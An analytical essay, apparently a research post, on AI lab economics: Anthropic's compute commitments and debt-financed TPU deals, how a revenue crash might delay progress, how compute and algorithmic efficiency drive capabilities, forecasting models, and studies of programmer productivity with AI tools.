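A lab that orders too little computing power loses some profit and perhaps some customers to rivals, but one that orders too much can go bankrupt. Amodei thought that ordering $1 trillion a year would ruin Anthropic even if sales reached $800 billion, because the contracts would run for about five years and cost $5 trillion in total. If tenfold growth came a year late, sales at the end of 2027 would be only $100 billion. He therefore planned to order hundreds of billions of dollars' worth, and accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve everyone.

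Patel objected that someone who expects what Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years should buy far more. If no company wanted to hire the geniuses, he argued, they could start their own. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure when the money would follow. He said trillions in revenue might come one or two years after such a system, and that he could stretch the estimate to five (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). On that view, a lab could build a general system and still go bankrupt while waiting for customers to change how they work.

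Anthropic's growth in 2026 fell between his two cases. Its third-quarter sales ran at $68 billion a year, already past the $50 billion that fivefold growth implied for December but short of the $100 billion that tenfold growth implied. The company also ran short of compute, the mistake it had preferred to make, and paid $5 billion that quarter to rent more at short notice. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, a company in such a shortage can also limit customers' use or make new customers wait.

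### How $34.5 billion of chips reached Anthropic on credit

Labs can also have someone else buy the machines. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, which supplies Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of TPUs, AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom.

Anthropic first agreed to lease racks of chips for five years. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, which exists only for this deal, borrows the money to buy the racks and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic's lease payments pay the interest and gradually repay the debt. If the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the racks. Using a separate company lets lenders assess one lease and one set of machines without assessing the rest of Anthropic's or Broadcom's business.

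Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lenders, with Blackstone and several global banks. They committed $34.5 billion but release it in about sixteen stages as the racks arrive, so they never lend much more than the value of the equipment they could seize. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

The lenders fall into three groups, called tranches, which differ in who gets paid first and whether Broadcom stands behind the debt.

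| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers any shortfall in what they are owed, up to a reported $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying while the whole debt was outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, the A lenders would receive that $15 billion and another $15 billion from Broadcom, while the B lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would get back $2 billion. If the racks were worthless, Broadcom would pay $29 billion and even the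 A lenders would lose $1 billion.

Broadcom takes this risk because it earns money on every TPU system that goes into use. Its guarantee explains only part of the gap between 5.75 and 8.5 percent, because the A2 lenders also get paid first. The $4.5 billion from the B lenders is a better measure of how far investors trust Anthropic itself, because only the racks and Anthropic's promise protect it.

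Lenders financed the buildings that house the chips in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. A company called Fluidstack rents the finished buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's support, the project at one site, Lake Mariner, pays 7.75 percent interest. Google received rights to buy shares in that site's developer, TeraWulf, in return for its support.

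### Will lenders keep lending?

Anthropic announced this building programme in November 2025, when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion, and the deals have since raised nearly $50 billion of debt. Much of that debt was arranged before Anthropic's sales jumped. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of compute in the near term, provided established suppliers keep carrying part of the risk. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

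Epoch AI published this in August, and by the autumn borrowing terms had worsened. Anthropic was arranging another chip deal, for about 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs, in which funds linked to Blackstone planned to lend $9 billion at a yield above 10 percent, according to 吕. The lenders taking the most risk in the earlier deal had accepted 8.5 percent. Ortutay reports that borrowing had become more expensive across the industry, partly because lenders feared inflation and partly because they thought AI companies had taken on too much debt. Ortutay also reports that several technology companies had dropped plans to list their shares. The investor Ken Griffin said that investors were almost certainly in an AI bubble.

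The higher yield makes only a modest difference to what Anthropic would pay. If it repaid the $34.5 billion in equal yearly instalments over five years, it would pay about $8.2 billion a year at an average of 6 percent, roughly the rate on the original deal, and $9.1 billion at 10 percent. A lab whose sales have multiplied several times in a year can afford that 11 percent increase. The two yields may also not be comparable, because the Blackstone debt could rank lower or carry other risks.

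Being refused a loan would do more damage than paying more for one, and so far lenders and shareholders have turned down the weaker applicants. Anthropic completed the largest share sale on record in the same weeks that OpenAI struggled to finish a round a fifth of the size. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore held through the autumn for Anthropic, which has stronger finances. It is already shakier for OpenAI, and it depends on suppliers such as Broadcom being able to offer more guarantees.

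### What the labs have promised to pay

In early November, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute, with payments running to 2045. Of this, $213.8 billion is conditional or can be cancelled, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The total does not include a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About a week later, the company raised the total to $900.9 billion. It has to pay $70.7 billion of that in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to owe $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

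Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has committed to pay for compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic owes much of that money even if its services sell poorly, while many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than three months of sales at the time. Anthropic has been offering discounts to large customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. It told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expected growth to slow.

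If Anthropic's sales stopped growing, it could still pay almost all of the compute bills due by the end of 2030, but it would have nothing left for later ones. It had $131 billion before the November share sales, by Mowshowitz's count, so it now has about $249 billion before fees. If sales stay at $68 billion a year and costs apart from compute stay at $23 billion, their third-quarter rate without the one-off donation charge, it would have $45 billion a year for compute, or about $190 billion by the end of 2030. With its savings, it could pay about $440 billion of the $451.6 billion due by then, and none of the $449 billion due afterwards. If sales fell by half straight away, its money would run out around the middle of 2029.

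These sums are rough, and Anthropic could also cancel some contracts, cut other costs and raise more capital, although capital would be hardest to raise when sales were falling. The sums do show that Anthropic could survive several years without growth, which it could not have done before its earlier growth attracted new capital.

OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments in July, according to Deutscher. That is about thirteen times its run rate, the same ratio as Anthropic's, but OpenAI is more exposed because its sales don't cover its current costs, leaving nothing for future ones.

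### Who would bear the losses

If revenue fell short, Anthropic's shareholders, who have included the public since November, would lose first, followed by lenders and suppliers. In the TPU deal, Broadcom stands to lose far more than the B lenders, and Google has taken on part of the risk for the buildings. Cape Fear Advisors found the details of the chip debt scattered across the filings of four other companies, so an investor who read only Anthropic's accounts would get an incomplete picture of who owes what.

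Some suppliers also invest in the AI companies that buy from them. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, $5 billion immediately and the rest as Anthropic met certain milestones, according to the investment site inter.capital. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. The arrangement gives Anthropic cash and Amazon a large customer, but if Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both its stake and its sales to Anthropic. Those sales are also weaker evidence of demand, because part of the money came from Amazon.

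The large cloud companies have other businesses to absorb such losses, though they are spending heavily. In February Ma reported that Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending in 2026 and Alphabet, Google's parent, up to $185 billion. The companies' annual results show 2025 operating cash flow of about $140 billion for Amazon and about $165 billion for Alphabet. Unless their cash flow rose as fast as their spending, they would have to use savings or borrow. Smaller cloud companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out are in a weaker position. 吕 points to their dependence on a few customers, the cost of their debt and how quickly chips lose value.

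### Which research would a lab cut first?

A revenue shortfall could at first leave a lab with more compute for research, because the chips are already there and the lab owes the money either way. Amodei described a lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. If customers wanted only half as much, serving them would take $25 billion of compute, leaving $75 billion for research instead of $50 billion. The lab would lose $25 billion that year but probably train a better model.

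The lab would make cuts when it next had to order, or when it could get out of a contract. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic could give up this capacity, and compute rented at short notice, fastest. Staff would be easier to cut than long leases, so Anthropic might end up with more chips per researcher than it wanted.

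No lab has published a plan for such cuts, but the accounts suggest which would come first. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so it would protect the next release and the work that leads directly to it. A lab short of money would probably cut the research furthest from a product, including safety research that doesn't help sell a model or meet a legal requirement.

Some long-term work would probably survive a revenue shortfall. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan built around "closing the loop", which means using AI systems to do the research that produces better ones, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company that believes this would cut almost anything else first. A shortfall might therefore lead a lab to focus its research on automating AI development rather than turn away from general systems.

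### Would a crash delay general systems?

Losing outside money could delay progress because much of the growth depends on it. If investors stopped covering OpenAI's losses, the company would have to cut its costs by about half, and much of the cut would fall on research compute because serving customers brings in money. Data centres take time to build, so any not ordered in 2027 would be missing in 2028 and 2029, even if confidence returned in the meantime. Amodei estimated that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and that the yearly addition was tripling. If a crash held additions at the 2026 level for two years and tripling then resumed, every later level would come two years late. Labs would continue to find better methods, but the experiments they use to find them also need compute.

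Others expect that a crash would mostly change who does the work. If Anthropic stopped paying for its TPUs, Broadcom would take over the lease or sell the racks and look for another user. Google and Meta fund their frontier labs with income from other businesses, and Meta planned to spend as much as $135 billion on capital projects in 2026. In a crash, they could buy chips cheaply and hire researchers from failing labs. Those labs might also survive. Xie Siyuan, an investor whom 吕 interviewed, thinks the leading companies would quickly show a profit if the industry stopped spending on expansion and larger models. Ortutay notes that people compare the AI boom with American railway building in the late nineteenth century, when many companies went bankrupt but trains kept running on their tracks under new owners.

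Chips are less useful to a later owner than railway lines, because they lose much of their value within about five years. A buyer of a bankrupt lab's chips would get a few good years of compute, then need new chips from suppliers that had just lost money on their guarantees. The argument also depends on the richer companies continuing to spend. That is likely if one lab fails because its customers have moved to a rival, since the revenue would move too. It is much less likely if customers everywhere pay less than expected, because Amazon and Alphabet justify their own spending with the same demand forecasts, and their shareholders would want it cut.

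A crash confined to OpenAI or Anthropic would probably delay progress towards general AI by months, while the work moved to other companies. A fall in demand across the whole industry could delay it by years. That longer delay might end suddenly, because the first company to regain its investors' confidence could use the idle chips and cheap data centres, a "compute overhang", for a much larger training run than any before.

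## Does product revenue make more capable models arrive sooner?

A fall in AI spending would delay general systems only if that spending had been bringing them closer. In the compute feedback loop that You and Bye describe, it does so because better models earn more revenue, which buys more compute, which makes better models. If any of those steps fails, chatbot sales have little effect on when general systems arrive. They would also have little effect if Google, Meta or governments would have paid for the same compute anyway.

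Better models earn more, as Anthropic's jump in sales after Claude Opus 4.5 suggests, and investors add to the effect by paying many times yearly sales for shares in the labs. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes how revenue pays for the compute that keeps this cycle going. He thinks an acceleration may have begun in early 2026 but considers it too early to tell. It is harder to determine how much the extra compute speeds up progress, and how much of it the labs would have had without product revenue.

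### What faster growth in compute is worth

A lab can make a more capable model by using more compute or by using better software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by the compute it saves. If a new method lets a lab reach last year's best result with a sixth of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has risen sixfold, and a training run of the same size now does the work of one six times larger. The two sources of progress therefore multiply:

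effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a general system needs 10,000 times the effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) of today's best models. The true figure is unknown. If compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and reaching that level takes log 10,000 ÷ log 24, or about 2.9 years. It takes 3.7 years if compute only doubles each year, and 5.1 years if compute stops growing.

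On these numbers, methods contribute more to progress than compute growth does. Compute accounts for about 44 percent of progress in the fastest case, measured in logarithms because the two factors multiply. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar estimate, attributing perhaps 20 to 40 percent of overall progress to sources that include larger training runs and more spending on data.

The sixfold rate is uncertain, and the value of extra compute depends heavily on it. If the rate were threefold a year, the wait would be 3.7 years with compute growing fourfold a year and 8.4 years with no compute growth. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a far higher rate, sixtyfold, for models that match a capability other models already have. At that rate the two waits would be 1.7 and 2.2 years, so compute growth would hardly matter. But the sixtyfold rate probably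 doesn't apply at the frontier, where nobody has yet shown which methods work.

### Better methods also need compute

The multiplication leaves out the fact that researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use compute. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would not keep rising sixfold a year.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* includes this dependence. METR is a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Its model describes the growth of algorithmic efficiency, S, with one equation:

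S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here S′ is the speed at which efficiency improves, L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and C is compute. As f rises, researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the same staff gets more done. The exponents α and ζ set how much research output rises with labour and with compute. The exponent β sets how much harder each new improvement is to find than the last.

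METR describes its values for the exponents as educated guesses. The midpoints of its ranges are about 0.21 for research staff (α) and 0.69 for compute (ζ). With those values, doubling the research staff raises output by only 16 percent, while halving compute cuts it by 38 percent. That cut would immediately reduce an efficiency gain of sixfold a year to about threefold.

The table compares the simple multiplication with a version that uses METR's equation. Both start with efficiency rising sixfold a year. The second also assumes that the human staff doubles every year, f stays fixed, and β is 0.65, its middle value.

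| Growth in compute | Years to a 10,000-fold gain if methods improve regardless | Years if methods depend on research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Twofold a year | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| None | 5.1 | 27 |

No company could double its staff 27 times, so the last figure is not a forecast. With β at 0.3, the lowest value METR considers, the wait without compute growth is still 11 years. The comparison suggests that compute growth matters much more than the simple model implies, because labs also use today's compute to make discoveries that they build on later. AI systems that take over research work would shorten the waits. Anthropic's engineers already ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

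Compute and methods are hard to separate partly because some methods help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that cuts the compute needed for a small run by 10 percent but quadruples efficiency in a run 100,000 times larger. A lab without large computers would miss most of that gain. Davidson thinks this has little effect on how fast AI could improve through software alone, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and their compute changes little in that time.

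Engineers also put a lot of work into keeping chips busy as clusters grow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a company that keeps using the same share of its chips' computing power while training bigger models appears from outside to have bought more compute without making any algorithmic progress. Its engineers may have had to invent a lot to keep that share from falling.

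Money can also improve models through better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of each year's public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. Together, these gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year, far below the sixfold estimate. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier run, and they left out the later stages of training where labs have recently made much of their progress. If their result also holds at the frontier, a lab with more revenue could buy faster progress by paying people to write, collect and filter better training material.

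### What the money has bought so far

Spending on chips jumped after the first successful product, ChatGPT. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, the year after its release, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which credits OpenAI with starting the boom. OpenAI's data-centre power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending has grown faster, about fourfold a year.

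ChatGPT contributed to the 2023 jump more by showing that hundreds of millions of people wanted such a product than by bringing in money. OpenAI's sales were still small next to what the industry spent on chips. Sales pay for compute more directly in 2026, at least at Anthropic, whose revenue now exceeds its compute bill.

Much of the revenue from AI products buys labs a larger share of the compute that already exists. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The world's supply roughly tripled that year, while OpenAI's quadrupled. Frontier labs can outbid other users. The price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the two labs probably caused the increase.

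Whether renting more chips brings general systems closer depends on who would otherwise have used them. Anthropic now rents a data centre called Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from SpaceX, whose own frontier lab, xAI, used to train models there. The deal strengthened one frontier lab at the expense of another, but it may still have sped up frontier progress if Anthropic makes better use of the chips. Frontier research gains more when a lab takes over chips that would otherwise have recommended videos on a social network. Higher rents also encourage manufacturers to make more chips, but new chip factories take years to build.

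Only part of the extra compute goes to research. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training, a smaller share than in 2024, and the rest to serve customers.

### Do bigger budgets make better models?

The strongest evidence against a simple loop from revenue to capability comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

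A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, or about 1.4 percent of the $9.86 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. This estimate assumes the run uses H100 chips, which can perform about 10^15 operations a second, at an average of 40 percent of that speed. The run would then take about 70 million chip-hours, at $2 each.

According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure covers reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. It doesn't cover every model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more, so the largest runs may still matter most for the most capable models.

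Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models shows how much new methods can achieve without a larger first stage of training. In that stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

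| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o and score far higher. GPT-4.5, the product of OpenAI's most expensive training run of the period, predicts text better than any of them but scores below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet followed the same pattern, with nearly identical text-prediction loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

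Progress also sped up when this method spread. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public version of the index began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024. A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which the labs train to work through a problem before answering. Spending more on a bigger pretraining run in 2024 would have improved capabilities less than discovering how to train reasoning models did.

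This weakens the claim that revenue helps by making training runs bigger, but not the claim that it helps labs find better methods, because o1 and o3 required experiments too. Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Final training runs take only a small part of research compute, so a company can train its best models cheaply and yet depend on a very large compute budget.

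Purchased compute can also sit for a long time before it leads to a better model. In November 2026 OpenAI published a loss-based measure for 13 models going back to 2022. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the measure had been improving about seven times as fast since February 2026 as in the years before. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used compute that had built up. gw doesn't treat this as proven but thinks any other explanation would have to be more convincing. If it's right, customers' money bought chips in 2024 and 2025 whose full effect on pretraining came only in 2026, when the methods were ready.

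### Where growth runs into limits

OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips forever. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two labs start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

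The industry already spends almost $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, which takes most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. Once the spare share was gone, spending would have to more than double every year to keep compute growing fourfold a year, even though computing keeps getting cheaper. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 percent of today's world economy. Epoch AI concludes that spending on this scale would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

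Power is also a limit. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, twice as much as in 2025. It named grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as causes of delay, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). If OpenAI kept tripling its power capacity every year, it would have about 154 gigawatts by the end of 2029. Running constantly, that capacity would use about 1,350 terawatt-hours a year, more than the agency expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. OpenAI's growth will therefore slow well before then, whatever its sales.

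Better software can let labs do more with the chips they already have. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity to run agents for customers grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. A lab short of chips can therefore keep raising its sales for a while, though it has to divide the chips between customers and research.

The money investors can provide is also limited. Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, found that the total capital raised by OpenAI was growing 2.2-fold a year and Anthropic's 3.5-fold. If Anthropic's trend continued, it would have raised about $270 billion by July 2027 and $520 trillion by July 2033, more than all the wealth in the world today. Anthropic had already raised about $259 billion by November 2026, putting it ahead of the trend. Only new wealth created by AI could sustain such growth for long, and that wealth would have to come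 in as revenue. You and Bye make a similar calculation from sales. If the two labs' combined revenue kept tripling each year, it would equal the size of the current world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but either growth will slow within six years or AI will have transformed the economy by then.

Progress could continue despite these limits, because labs could train better models with a fixed amount of compute, and chips would keep accumulating and improving even if yearly spending were flat. But past a certain point, more sales would mainly raise the price of scarce chips and power, and would speed up the arrival of better models much less than they do now.

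### What if there had been no paying customers?

Google and Meta would probably have built large AI systems without selling chatbots. By Epoch AI's middle estimates, their frontier labs together used about 2.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with 2.9 million at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Advertising pays for most of the computing at Google's and Meta's labs. Both companies also own many more chips. Google uses some of them to serve cloud customers, and Meta uses some to choose the posts and ads people see. They would have needed chips for this work even if no one had ever paid for a chatbot.

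Google's and Meta's spending in 2025 is a poor guide to what they would have spent without commercial competition, because by then their rivals had products that hundreds of millions of people used. Meta moved decisively towards frontier AI only in late 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg began offering top researchers enormous pay packages. Google's cloud business also earns money by renting chips to other AI developers, including Anthropic. Without paying customers for AI, both companies would have had less reason to hurry and less evidence for shareholders that the spending was worthwhile.

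Governments could have afforded to develop more capable models, but before ChatGPT none was spending nearly as much on AI as a frontier lab does today. El Capitan, a supercomputer that the US government bought for nuclear weapons research, cost about $600 million. OpenAI has budgeted that much for compute every four or five days in 2026. Governments might have spent more if they had seen AI as a military contest, but ChatGPT's success is one of the main reasons they came to see it that way.

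The two models above can convert guesses about a world without paying customers into an estimated delay. Suppose that in that world, frontier compute would have doubled each year for three years, when it actually quadrupled each year. The frontier would have ended the period with an eighth of the compute it actually had. If methods had improved at the same speed regardless, it would have been about eight months behind. If methods depended on compute as in METR's equation, it would have been about 14 months behind.

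| Growth in frontier compute without customers, over three years | Delay if methods improve regardless | Delay if methods depend on research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year (others replace all the money) | None | None |
| Twofold a year | 8 months | 14 months |
| None | 16 months | 26 months |

The middle row seems the most plausible. Google and Meta had the money and the researchers, but they would have had to choose between their existing businesses and a technology with no proven market. No growth is hard to believe, since both were already buying chips for other uses. The first three years of product revenue, and the investment it attracted, therefore probably brought the frontier forward by 6 to 18 months. This estimate is rough, and it could be too high if a later burst of spending on cheaper chips would have made up for a slower start.

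Fast revenue growth is also evidence of progress, even when it doesn't cause it. Customers pay more for models that do more useful work, so sales would rise quickly even if nearly all progress came from better methods and none from extra compute. You and Bye treat continued growth as both evidence about where AI is heading and a source of money. Counting the whole rise in sales as a cause of faster progress would confuse these two roles.

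### What forecasters assume about investment

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability depend on assumptions about how fast compute will grow, and so about how long someone will keep paying for it. Davidson's compute-centric model, an influential early example published in 2023, estimates how much effective compute is needed to automate most work and how quickly spending and research will supply it. With its original settings, the model gave 2040 for a general system. Compute and algorithmic efficiency then both grew faster than Davidson had assumed. Updating those two trends moved the model's middle estimate about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

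In Epoch AI's GATE model, an economy chooses how much to spend on chips and AI research based on the returns it expects. Automation then makes the economy richer, so it can invest more. This is the compute feedback loop on the scale of the whole economy. With its middle settings, GATE projects a general system in 2034.

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, instead takes the growth of the leading company's compute and staff as given. It forecasts when AI will be able to do all of a leading lab's programming. With one creator's settings, the middle estimate is around the end of 2031, about five years later than the early 2027 estimate for a similar milestone in its creators' previous model. Adding the compute that experiments need, which the old model had ignored, accounted for about one year of the difference, and lower projections for compute and staff accounted for about another.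 Most of the rest came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the programming.

METR's model is a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. It assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then twofold in 2030, and more slowly every year after that. Its middle forecast is that AI will be able to do 99 percent of AI research and development in 2032. METR tested how this date changes with the model's main parameters and found that the largest delays come from high β, meaning that improvements quickly get harder to find, and from AI ability turning slowly into automated work. It did not vary compute growth.

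Solving the same equations for different paths, with each parameter at the middle of METR's range, shows how much the date depends on the path. METR's own path gives early 2033, a little later than its published middle forecast.

| Growth in compute from 2026 | When AI can do 99 percent of AI research |
|---|---|
| METR's path, 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and slower afterwards | Early 2033 |
| About 1.6-fold a year until 2029 and slower afterwards | Around 2040 |
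| None | Not this century, with about two-thirds automated by 2031 |

The delays are much longer than in the simple multiplication because they build on one another. Less compute means fewer discoveries, so AI takes over research work from humans later. In the middle row, sales and investment still grow, but much more slowly than in 2026.

These results probably exaggerate the effect at the later stages. METR deliberately used cautious assumptions, including that AI never takes over all research work and that its judgement about which experiments to run doesn't improve separately from its other abilities. The AI Futures Model includes improving judgement. In about 38 percent of its simulations under one set of settings, that improvement alone would make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last once AI could do all the research. In those cases, a lab would need growing compute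 to reach that point and much less of it afterwards. A fall in revenue in 2027 would therefore delay general systems a great deal, but a fall after AI had taken over the research would delay them very little.

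## Do the products themselves help to build the next model?

The products a lab sells can provide labour and data as well as money. Anthropic sells Claude Code and also uses it to write most of its own software. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's production codebase, up from a few percent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Users' ratings, corrections and working sessions give a lab data on where its model fails.

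### Are programmers faster with AI?

METR has made most of the public measurements.

| Period | Participants | Method | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 experienced open-source developers | Random choice, task by task, of whether they could use AI | 19% more time (likely range 2% to 39% more) |
| From August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | Same | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
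| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | Same | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| January 2026 | 7 METR staff, 5,305 Claude Code sessions | A model estimated how long each task would have taken by hand | 1.5 to 13 times faster on those tasks |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Survey | 1.4 to 2 times as much value, 3 times the speed |

The first trial became famous because the developers were slower with AI but believed they were about 20 percent faster, a gap that Willison also noted. It tested the tools of early 2025, before Claude Code became generally available, and is now of historical interest.

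The second trial probably understates the gain. METR (2026) cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR treats its results as only very weak evidence of the size of the gain.

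The session analysis has the opposite fault, because METR counted only tasks that staff had chosen to give to Claude Code, and people choose the tasks that suit it.

### Why people overestimate the gain

Anthropic also surveys its own staff, and in February 2026 the median answer was that Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. For the stronger Mythos Preview, the average answer was fourfold, according to Todd. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the true gain in labour productivity at about 1.6-fold.

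Greenblatt's lower figure is easier to believe, because surveys like these tend to give estimates that are too high. People are poor at guessing how long a task would have taken without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong by about 40 percentage points. People also count time saved on work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour, when it would have taken 20 by hand, has worked 20 times faster. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as two hours of ordinary work, the researcher has produced only twice the value of an ordinary hour.

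METR's survey asked about speed and value separately for this reason. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain in value or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the earlier developers had been. Another problem with the survey is that only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

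Anthropic's surveys were smaller. Fewer than 20 people answered its survey on Opus 4.6, and 130 answered a poll on Mythos in the company's chat system. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey in it offered little evidence about risk, citing the survey's size and wording and the difficulty of getting realistic answers to such questions.

### What eight times as much code implies

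Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what the eightfold rise in code from Anthropic's engineers would mean for research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI has not helped with the other half. In the simplest economic model, research output rises 2.8-fold, the square root of eight.

Kwa's estimate stays between 2.7 and 3.1 whether code is a better or worse substitute for the rest of the work. If researchers can't replace thinking with coding, they will spend a smaller share of their time on code, so writing eight times as much code means they code more than 20 times faster and have far more time to think. If they can, they will code nearly all day, and coding about four times faster is enough to explain the increase.

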